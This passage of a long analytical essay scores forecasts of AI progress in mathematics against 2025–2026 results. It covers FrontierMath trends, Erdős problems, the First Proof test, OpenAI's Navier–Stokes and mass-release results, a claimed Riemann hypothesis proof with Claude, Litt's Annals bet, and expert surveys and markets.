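|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 50% | 38% |
| 3 | 26% | Impossible (250%) | 77% |

After three years, the straight-line and logistic forecasts are 51 points apart, although both are based on the same two scores. The choice between them matters most when scores are low, as they were on MATH in 2021 and on FrontierMath at the end of 2024.

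Todd's mistake about scales matters much less for FrontierMath in 2026. The score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40.7% at the end of the year, about eight and a half months later. Extending this trend by another eight and a half months, to mid-September 2026, gives 62% on a straight line and 67% on a logistic curve. An exponential gives 87%, which is closer to the actual 94%, but it would have passed 100% soon afterwards. Correcting the mistake by using a logistic curve would still have given a forecast 27 points too low.

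On the logistic scale, progress in 2026 was nearly three times as fast as in the previous eight and a half months. The odds multiplied by about 23, compared with 2.9 in the earlier period. Epoch's corrections account for some of this, but the rest looks like real acceleration. Todd mentions in passing that he also gave too little weight to acceleration. That was probably the larger error for 2026, and a forecaster couldn't have avoided it just by choosing a better curve. Todd says he had corrected his two main mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts were more accurate after that.

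### Why a short horizon is not enough

Forecasts of a year or less have not been consistently more accurate than longer ones. The Hypermind forecasters were less than a year from their deadline when they missed the jump on MATH, and Prieto found no clear loss of accuracy between Metaculus questions that resolved within a year and those that took about two. Shorter forecasts do seem more reliable on FrontierMath, where AI Digest's respondents were right about the end of 2025 and LEAP's experts were fairly close, but the experts' forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were far too low.

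Forecasters with good records have also been wrong over short periods. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in AI Digest's survey, published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January. By early March, her forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete looked clearly too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

The one-year forecasts succeeded when progress continued at roughly the pace forecasters had already seen, as on MATH after Minerva, and failed when it sped up. A long forecast is more likely to fail mainly because it covers more years in which progress can speed up.

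Some forecasters do expect too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that the quantities the scenario predicted were advancing at about 65% of its pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later revised this to about 75%. LEAP's experts made a much larger error in the other direction on FrontierMath. They expected AI to take more than five years to get from 19% to 75%, but it took less than a year and a half. The comparison is a little unfair to LEAP's experts, because it sets one benchmark on which AI did unusually well against an average of many measures.

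## What AI has proved in research mathematics, and out of how many attempts

Somebody already knows the answer to every FrontierMath problem. During 2026 AI also began to solve problems that nobody had solved, starting with obscure ones and reaching the Riemann hypothesis by November. People had made forecasts about such problems too. Scoring those forecasts requires knowing which problems AI solved, how much of the work it did, and how many other problems it tried and failed to solve.

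### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and often offered cash prizes for solutions. In 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, which listed nearly 1,000 by August 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the list became an informal benchmark for AI because it gathers problems of widely varying difficulty, mostly from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do relatively well.

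Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who later got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem in Epoch AI's collection, started giving Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The model made little progress when they told it that a problem was open, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333, which he announced as the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. On 4 January the pair got GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about divisibility, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Harmonic's tool Aristotle verified the proof in Lean.

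"Open" on Bloom's site therefore means only that nobody there knows of a solution. In January a Google DeepMind team reported that it had run its Gemini model on 700 open problems from the site and found new solutions to four and old, forgotten solutions to nine more. Finding a lost proof is useful, but it is a different skill from inventing one, and counting all 13 as new mathematics would more than triple the number of new solutions.

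In May another DeepMind team announced that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 problems on its own, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The team tried only problems that somebody had already written in formal logic. If each attempt cost $300, the whole run cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each problem solved.

These numbers look small next to how many problems people were already solving. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before AI played much of a part, 111 problems on Bloom's site went from open to solved, though some of those were also rediscoveries. Most of the new AI solutions in early 2026 came from hobbyists and students using public models, which surprised Bloom, and nobody knows how many problems they tried.

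### First Proof

A test called First Proof largely avoids the problem of forgotten solutions. In February 2026, the 11 mathematicians who designed it published ten lemmas (smaller results used to prove a theorem) from papers they had written but not yet released, so no model could have had access to the proofs. AI companies and anyone else had a week to prove the lemmas.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each posted answers to all ten problems, according to Howlett (2026) in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Five of OpenAI's proofs and six of DeepMind's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of DeepMind's six. Between them the companies solved about eight problems. The best public models had solved only two in the team's own tests, and outside groups that set several models to check one another's work added one more. Google said nobody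 had helped its system, but the organisers had no way to check this, so human input could explain some of the gap between three and eight.

For the second round, in June, the organisers insisted on running the models themselves. Only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed. Mathematicians from many fields supplied ten problems, and paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade the answers, accepting a proof if a journal would have asked only for minor revisions. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University solved six or seven of the ten, depending on how strictly the graders applied that standard, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). It was built around OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, which could consult a "council" of other models when it got stuck. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four or five.

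Public models thus solved two or three problems in February and between four and seven in June. The two sets of problems were different, and ten problems is a very small sample. A system that solves six of ten could easily have a true success rate between about 31% and 83%.

The 60% success rate is far higher than DeepMind's 2.5% on the Erdős problems a month earlier. Most of the difference probably comes from how people chose the problems. Mathematicians had already proved the First Proof lemmas during their ordinary work, and in one case the AI carried out a method that the mathematicians who posed the problem had thought of but found too tedious. The Erdős problems still open in 2026 were the ones left after others had tried to solve them.

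### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. Suppose you mark n points on a plane and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. A row of points one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A more carefully scaled grid gives a count that grows slightly faster than n. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

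Most mathematicians believed him. OpenAI's model found arrangements that break the limit, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper and presented a simpler version. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it. Within weeks, people substantially improved on the result, and a group that included Bloom used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

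OpenAI followed this on 1 August with ten more results from an unreleased model called Astra, three of them on Erdős problems. *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), a blog post by a pseudonymous number theorist, repeats a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get those ten. That would be a success rate of 2%, though one reader replied that OpenAI was also said to have plenty of unreleased results, which would make the true rate higher.

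### Navier–Stokes and what counts as an AI result

The Navier–Stokes prize problem asks whether a smoothly moving fluid can "blow up", with the speed at some point becoming infinite. The official version allows an outside force to push the fluid, as a propeller would, as long as the force is also smooth.

OpenAI proved on 8 September that blowup can happen. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working continuously for about a hundred years, and exchanged almost five million messages. An OpenAI researcher put the cost of the computation at several million dollars. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, which verified it.

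The strategy came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who built solutions out of infinitely many layers that are each harmless alone but together produce a blowup. Combining the layers also combined their forces, however, and the resulting force wasn't smooth enough for the prize. The agents found a version of the construction with a smooth force.

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had solved several closely related problems with help from AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI admits that it took up Navier–Stokes after hearing a rumour, not quite true, that the pair had solved a prize problem. Buckmaster appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had access to the pair's work. Live Science reports that OpenAI denies seeing the work.

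The dispute matters less for scoring forecasts than it does to the people involved, because Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on language models, so AI did much of the work on either account. It does bear on how independently OpenAI's agents worked. Even on OpenAI's account, somebody had told the company that the problem was probably within reach, which helps a lot in choosing which famous problem to spend millions of dollars on.

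Epoch AI counts a problem in its own collection of open problems as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI, and it mostly relies on the authors to say whether they did. It refused to count one solution because an author said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. The Navier–Stokes result could fail this test if the core idea is the layered cascade, and pass it if the core idea is the smooth force. Counting it seems fairer, because human mathematicians also build on published strategies and get credit for the missing step.

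### 372 results in one day

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent. That is much more autonomy than a chatbot has when a person corrects it over several rounds. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. But OpenAI chose the problems and published its prompts for only ten of them.

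OpenAI also published the number of problems it had tried, about 4,000 (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026). Counting all 372 problems as successes gives a success rate of 9.3%. But OpenAI classes only 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The success rate for full solutions alone is 5.9%.

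One partial result in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) concerns how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians already knew that seven are enough and that four are not. The new result shows that five are not enough either, so the answer must be six or seven. This is real progress on a famous puzzle, but a forecast that AI would solve it would remain unresolved.

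Lean had checked complete proofs for 42% of the 372 problems by 10 October, including the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The other proofs are less certain. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14. Some of the papers also depend on one another. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. It uses two other results from the same release, so an error in either would invalidate the proof.

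*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) described the proofs the next day, when hardly anyone had understood any of them. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, but thought its central construction was completely new. Other proofs make more use of familiar ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. He was stunned, and called both solutions deeply creative.

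The result that surprised number theorists most was about the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. The values of s at which it equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood "trivial" zeros, all of these values have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that the real part is always exactly 1/2.

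Until October, nobody could rule out zeros in any band of fixed width along the edges of this strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetrical, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Lean verified the proof. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mistake about what the proof shows. This result didn't come from OpenAI's usual procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computation.

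### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's model. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released the proof only as code for Lean. The code runs to 17 million lines, and by 25 November it had passed independent formal checks, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

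Counting primes illustrates the practical difference between the October and November results. There are about 280 trillion primes below 10^16. A standard formula estimates this number, and the positions of the zeros limit its error. If no zero has a real part above 7/8, the error is at most roughly (10^16)^(7/8), or 100 trillion, which is a weak bound. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the error is at most roughly (10^16)^(1/2), or 100 million.

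Claude's autonomy is harder to judge here than in the October release, where a single prompt was usually enough. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, thinks Alpöge may be better than anyone else at getting AI to prove new theorems, but can't tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power. Persiflage first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing the proof, then agreed with a critic that the comparison made Alpöge sound too passive.

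The mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge didn't fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, because the alternative was apparently to throw the proof away. Their dispute is a reasonable one about how mathematicians should behave, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. A commenter on the post observes that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups, a theorem mathematicians accepted long ago.

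### Why the success rate matters

Epoch AI calls a single result such as the unit distance proof an existence proof. It shows that AI can make a major contribution to mathematics, but not how often. Ten solutions could come from a system that solves every problem it attempts or from one that fails 49 times out of 50, and the two would affect mathematics very differently.

The number of results also rises when someone attempts more problems. DeepMind's January run found four new solutions and OpenAI's October release had 372 results, 93 times as many, but OpenAI tried nearly six times as many problems. The success rate rose by a factor of about 16, from 0.6% to 9.3%, or about 10 if only full solutions are counted. This is still a very large improvement for nine months, and it probably understates the change, because many of the October problems were much more important than the typical Erdős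 problem.

| Date (2026) | Test | Solved | Tried | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Erdős problems, DeepMind, new solutions only | 4 | 700 | 0.6% | Quanta Magazine |
| February | First Proof, best company system | 5–6 | 10 | 50–60% | Howlett |
| February | First Proof, public models | 2–3 | 10 | 20–30% | Howlett |
| May | Erdős problems, DeepMind's best agent | 9 | 353 | 2.5% | Quanta Magazine |
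| June | First Proof, best public system | 6–7 | 10 | 60–70% | Howlett |
| August | OpenAI's ten results | 10 | About 500 (rumour) | 2% | Persiflage |
| October | OpenAI's release, all results | 372 | About 4,000 | 9.3% | Leech and colleagues |
| October | OpenAI's release, full solutions | 234 | About 4,000 | 5.9% | Leech and colleagues |

A success rate depends on the problems as much as on the AI, so these rates don't form a single trend. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with the 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become five times worse, so the October problems were presumably harder or the model spent less time on each. The pool of open problems also gets harder as AI solves the easier ones, so the success rate of a system that didn't improve would fall.

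The results also depend on how much computation the model gets. In October, it usually had a few hours of computation per problem. Navier–Stokes took 10,000 agents more than three days, so it would probably have counted as a failure under that procedure. The 9.3% is therefore closer to a lower limit on the model's ability than to a full measure of it.

Success rates also don't measure how much of people's time wrong answers can waste. In the first round of First Proof, OpenAI's model answered all ten problems, and about half of its answers were wrong. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Howlett that the models in that round had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with their correct proofs, often with the crucial mistake hidden in a long calculation. Lean removes most of this problem, which is one reason a 9% success rate with formal checking can be more useful than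 a 50% rate without it.

The best evidence would come from a list of problems fixed in advance and rated for difficulty. Epoch AI asks the mathematicians who contribute to its collection to estimate how many people have seriously tried each problem, with answers from 2–4 up to 50–100. For each solved problem, this estimate gives a rough measure of how much human effort had failed.

### The hundred most-discussed problems

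Companies rarely reveal how often they failed on the most famous problems, and Alpöge gave no number of attempts for the Riemann hypothesis. This matters less with a fixed list of problems, because the ones AI failed to solve or never tried still count in the total. The Millennium Prize Problems are a small list of this kind. Six remained at the start of 2026, and AI resolved two of them within eleven weeks of each other.

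*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives a much longer list, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. AI, or people with heavy AI assistance, resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months before December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the average was less than one a year. The previous record for a single year was four.

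The ranking doesn't depend on what an AI company chose to announce, so it is better evidence than most other counts. How often papers mention a problem is only a rough guide to its difficulty, and some much-discussed problems are closely related, so one new method may resolve several at once. But neither comes close to explaining a jump from less than one resolved problem a year to 32 in six months.

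The results in the October release bear on 90 of the top 500 problems in a ranking by ProofAtlas, a website that tracks mathematical results. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) explains that language models made the ranking by comparing problems in pairs and judging which was more important. The list includes some problems that are special cases of others on it. The count of 90 out of 500 is much weaker evidence than djbinder's 32 out of 100, because AI judged the importance of the problems and OpenAI judged the success of the results.

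djbinder found no support for some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. The suspicion was sensible after the summer, since the unit distance result was a counterexample and the Navier–Stokes result showed that solutions to the equations can break down. One failing case is enough to refute a general claim, and a machine can search for one for a very long time. But among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in the October release, 78 of 372, or 21%. The other results were mostly general proofs, like those of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis.

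## Forecasts and bets about research mathematics

Hardly anyone had forecast results like these. In September 2025, the median expert on LEAP's panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. AI researchers surveyed nine months earlier expected this in the 2050s. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who had followed the models closely, offered 3 to 1 odds against AI achieving something easier. A few people predicted very fast progress, but some of their other bold predictions failed.

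### The *Annals* bet

On 9 March 2025 Litt, who works on number theory and algebraic geometry at the University of Toronto, started a thread on X mocking what he saw as inflated predictions about AI. The thread led to a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Besiroglu bet $250 that AI would be able to write a paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* by 2030, and Litt agreed to pay $750 if it could.

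Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms for traders on Manifold in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. The best models of March 2030 would have to be able to research and write number theory papers themselves, as good as those the *Annals* was publishing in 2025, without detailed mathematical guidance and with at most $100,000 of computation per paper. That budget was a rough guess at what it costs to have a top mathematician write such a paper. Litt would judge whether the models met the terms.

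The stakes put a limit on what Litt can have believed. He stood to win $250 or lose $750, so if p was his probability that AI would succeed, his expected gain in dollars was

250 × (1 − p) − 750 × p = 250 − 1,000p.

This is positive only if p is below 25%. The same sum for Besiroglu is positive only if p is above 25%.

The bet doesn't show how far either man's estimate was from 25%. Litt might have believed 24% or 2%. He wrote at the time that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by 2030 but was "quite unlikely" to produce one on its own, and he expected models to do high-quality research within a couple of decades. So we can't calculate a lead in bits, as we could for Yudkowsky over Christiano. If AI met the terms, Litt's forecast could score no better than 0.56 on the Brier scale, the score for a forecast of 25%.

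Traders asked whether a single paper would be enough. Litt replied that the bet was about a capability, so AI would have to be able to produce such papers repeatedly. He wanted to find out whether the best models were better at research than top mathematicians. But he made an exception for a result like an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis on its own, which should settle the matter at once.

One trader then asked whether "repeatable" meant a few good papers out of thousands of attempts, or an average cost of at most $100,000 per good paper. On the second reading, the outcome of the bet depends on the success rate. If AI succeeded in 2% of its attempts, the rumoured rate for OpenAI's August results, each attempt could cost no more than $2,000.

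### Why Litt conceded early

In an interview with Epoch AI, apparently recorded in late 2025, Litt still seemed to expect to win his bet. He thought the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as easy or medium olympiad problems. He doubted that AI was raising mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two. The biggest obstacle, in his view, was that no model could do a task that takes a person six months. He did expect AI to settle some "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year, meaning ones that somebody had stated in print and, ideally, spent a few hours on.

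Litt changed his mind in February 2026, around the time of the first round of First Proof. "I now expect to lose this bet," he wrote in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. His dates had been moving gradually for a year, and the new forecast bothered him less than having misjudged the models that already existed. In a blog post about First Proof, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he wrote that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer".

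Litt conceded the bet in early August, a few days after OpenAI announced the ten results from its Astra model. He told Be Giant that AI had not yet done what the bet required but would very soon. The closest result was the unit distance proof in May, which Gowers would have recommended to the *Annals*. But that was only one proof, and the problem is in geometry, although the solution uses number theory.

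In 2025 the models had already learned an enormous amount of mathematics. A person who had learned that much would almost certainly be doing very good research, and the models weren't. Litt concluded that they must lack some abilities, and he expected them to take a long time to acquire these. He gave two reasons for having been wrong. The models acquired some of the abilities quickly, and they didn't need others because they are so far beyond people in certain respects that they can make up for what they lack.

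He had also wrongly assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. In August he described the models' best work as a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do. A month later, he thought they still lacked intuition and the ability to build theories and choose the right questions, among other things (Li and Litt, *Daniel Litt*, 2026).

A stricter judge could have refused to concede, because Litt had asked whether AI was better than top mathematicians at research, and by his own account it was better at only some kinds. But in 2025 he had written on Manifold that he didn't know how he would rule if models could write great papers in some parts of number theory and not in others, and that he would lean towards Besiroglu if the situation was unclear. Litt also had $750 at stake, which gave him a reason to rule the other way and makes his concession more credible.

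Later results support it. OpenAI's October release included major results in number theory, such as the one on the zeros of the zeta function. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Litt had named as the exception, followed in November. Because Alpöge had a part in that proof, it is unclear whether Claude did it "on its own", and nobody has said whether it cost less than $100,000.

### What traders made of the bet

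Manifold's traders correctly favored YES. The price of YES was 63% in October 2025, 56% in December and 63% again in April 2026, always far above the 25% at which Litt and Besiroglu had bet.

The April price is a little strange. Litt, who would decide the outcome, had said publicly two months earlier that he expected to lose, yet the price was no higher than in October. The market wasn't due to pay out until 2030, so traders had little to gain from correcting it. They may also never have taken Litt's scepticism very seriously.

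Some of the traders who bet against AI explained why. One had tried using public models for research, found that they made "grievous mistakes" on non-standard questions, and put the chance below 10%. Another worried that a company would claim success while hiding how much its staff had helped.

A third argued that success would have implausibly large consequences. The *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so at $100,000 each an AI company could match its yearly output for $4 million, or produce a hundred times as much for $400 million. Such a company could easily afford this, and could then pay for research on AI itself in the same way, setting off an explosion of progress. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that an AI able to write some *Annals* papers could write as many as anyone paid for, on any subject. Litt had made much the same assumption.

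The trader whose forecast looks best gave AI a more than 70% chance of being competitive with top mathematicians by 2030 and a less than 35% chance of being better across the board. AI became competitive within 18 months and is still not better at everything, at least in Litt's opinion.

### The survey of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. In the December 2024 round, more than 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve an important unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes 21 months after the survey.

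A median of 2054 doesn't mean that the researchers ruled out an earlier date. In earlier rounds, as Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains, each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves, and both steps took some judgement. A rough way to see what a median 30 years away implies for the near future is to assume the same chance of success every year. The probability of a solution within three years, by the end of 2027, would then be

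1 − 0.5^(3/30) ≈ 7%,

and the probability by September 2026 would be about 4%. These numbers depend on the assumption, but they show that the researchers' forecast was roughly as bad as Christiano's 8% for the olympiad and not hopelessly worse, as "2054" makes it sound.

The date also fits badly with the previous round. AI Impacts had run the survey in 2016, 2022 (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*) and 2023 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*), keeping most of the questions the same. In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers together gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Mathematical research is one of those tasks, so it is odd to expect a Millennium problem to remain unsolved for another seven years after that.

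It is more likely that the respondents answered each question by feel, without comparing their answers, than that they thought some of these problems were beyond any human or machine. The same survey also produced very different dates for automating tasks and automating occupations. If they did answer by feel, the 2054 date mostly meant "a long time from now".

### LEAP's Millennium question

LEAP's organisers asked a more precise question, how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by each of three dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025, just after the olympiad results.

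| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Most optimistic tenth of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 44.5% or more |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 65% or more |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 95% or more |

A straight line between the last two medians reaches 50% in about 2038, 16 years earlier than the AI researchers' median, though the two surveys were only nine months apart. The olympiad results probably explain some of the difference. LEAP's wording was also looser, since it counted human proofs if AI had contributed enough to them.

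For 2030, the median forecast was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The public, computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers gave similar answers.

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that his company was "close to solving" a Millennium Prize problem and that the result would come in a year or a year and a half. He didn't name the problem, but press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. In June the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said that AI was "very far away" from having anything serious to say about any of the problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that participants with high forecasts often cited Hassabis, while those with low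 ones mostly ignored him or dismissed him as a corporate spokesman.

Hassabis missed the date by only about two months, although OpenAI, not his own company, solved the problem. The Clay president's forecast proved wrong within 15 months. The executive with something to sell was more accurate than the neutral mathematician, whom most people would sensibly have trusted more.

Several participants with low forecasts also thought that language models could only recombine known techniques and that a Millennium problem would need an entirely new kind of AI. But Alpöge used Claude, a language model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. One participant doubted that any company would attempt one of the problems, since they are much harder than most economically useful work. OpenAI spent several million dollars on computation for a problem with a $1 million prize, so it evidently had reasons other than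 the prize money.

Todd, who was on the panel, gave 7% for the end of 2027 and calls this "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. His FrontierMath forecasts were higher than most people's, but his forecast on this question was below the median expert's.

### The two-year rule

Scoring these forecasts fairly requires checking their resolution criteria. LEAP's question resolves No unless there are credible reports by the Clay Institute that somebody has found a solution. If AI only assisted, a Yes also requires most of a panel of five specialists to agree that the AI's contribution was original and important and probably couldn't have been produced without AI.

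Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the LEAP paper, looked up the Clay Institute's rules for awarding its Millennium Prizes. A solution must be published in a suitable outlet, at least two years must pass after publication, and mathematicians must generally accept it. To win a prize by the end of 2027, somebody would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. Mayland therefore gave a probability of 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

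Even if a journal had published OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, the two-year wait would last until September 2028. On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question will therefore resolve No, although AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. The 2030 question could also resolve No. The only Millennium prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came about seven years after the proof, and a similar delay would put the Navier–Stokes prize in 2033.

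The question's own wording is less strict, since it requires reports that somebody has found a solution and doesn't mention the prize. The Clay Institute could report a solution before it awards any money. Participants evidently read the question differently, and many of those with low forecasts cited the two-year rule.

This makes the 10% for 2027 hard to interpret. Someone who wrote 2% because of the rule and someone who wrote 2% because language models can't do creative mathematics will get the same score, although only the second was wrong about AI. The effect can be large, as Mayland's three forecasts show. His forecast for 2030 was twice the median, but anyone who saw only his 2% for 2027 would have taken him for an extreme sceptic.

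### Thin markets on the same event

Forecasting sites had their own versions of the question, none with many participants. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In August 2025, the median forecast among its 18 forecasters was August 2035, and they gave a 26.8% chance to a date before 2030. AI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, but by June the median had moved four months later and the chance had slipped to 26.5%. Most of the forecasters seem to have stopped paying attention.

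In July 2025, two Manifold markets by the same creator gave different probabilities for the same event on the same day. On *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, traders gave 31% to the years 2025–2029, while on *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, they gave those years 55%. The first market split the years to 2050 into five options and the second split them into two, so traders may have spread their money over whatever options they saw. Manifold's forecast could therefore look better or worse depending on which market is used.

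### The bold forecasts, hits and misses together

Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Schmidt said on a podcast in July 2025 that "world class mathematicians" based on AI were likely to emerge within a year (transcript by The Singju Post, 2025). He reasoned that mathematics and programming use simpler languages than ordinary speech and need no data from the outside world, so companies could improve AI at both just by adding electricity.

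He didn't mention Millennium problems or say what would count as world class. By his deadline in July 2026, AI had produced one proof worthy of the *Annals* and solved most of the second set of First Proof problems. He was right if one excellent paper makes a mathematician world class. If it takes a body of such work, he was still much closer than Marcus but a few months early, because the largest results came between September and November.

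But Schmidt had made a similar pair of forecasts three months earlier, and only one came true. At a conference in Washington in April 2025, he said that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, as Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year* reports. That didn't happen, and Todd, writing in October 2026, finds no large effect on employment.

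In the same talk, transcribed in *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, Schmidt said AI would match the best graduate students in mathematics within a year. This was a good forecast. Ten months later, Quanta Magazine described First Proof as arguably the moment when the models finished graduate school. By July, Schmidt had softened his claim about programmers and expected "world class" AI programmers within one or two years.

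The mathematician Terence Tao predicted in 2023 that AI would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research by 2026, according to AI Beat's *The Wrong First Move*. In 2026 he credited ChatGPT Pro with a proof in one of his papers. "Trustworthy" overstates the reliability of models that had produced thousands of pages of wrong proofs in February, but Tao named a specific year three years in advance, which few other forecasters did.

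In early 2026, An predicted in *Forward looking* that by the end of the year AI would be better than the median professional mathematician at both writing and checking research-level proofs in ordinary language. The forecast was meant to be testable. The part about writing proofs looks right, since the median mathematician has never solved a famous open problem. The part about checking them is harder to judge without a contest between people and machines at finding mistakes.

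| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao | 2023 | AI a trustworthy co-author by 2026 | Roughly right |
| Hassabis | January 2025 | DeepMind solves a Millennium problem within 18 months | OpenAI did, after 20 months |
| Litt | March 2025 | At most 25% for *Annals*-quality number theory by 2030 | Conceded after 17 months |
| Schmidt | April 2025 | AI replaces most programmers within a year | Wrong |
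| Schmidt | April 2025 | AI matches top graduate students in mathematics within a year | Right |
| Clay president | June 2025 | AI "very far away" from the Millennium problems | Wrong within 15 months |
| Schmidt | July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians within a year | Right, or a few months early |
| An | Early 2026 | AI better than the median mathematician at writing proofs by the end of 2026 | Looks right |

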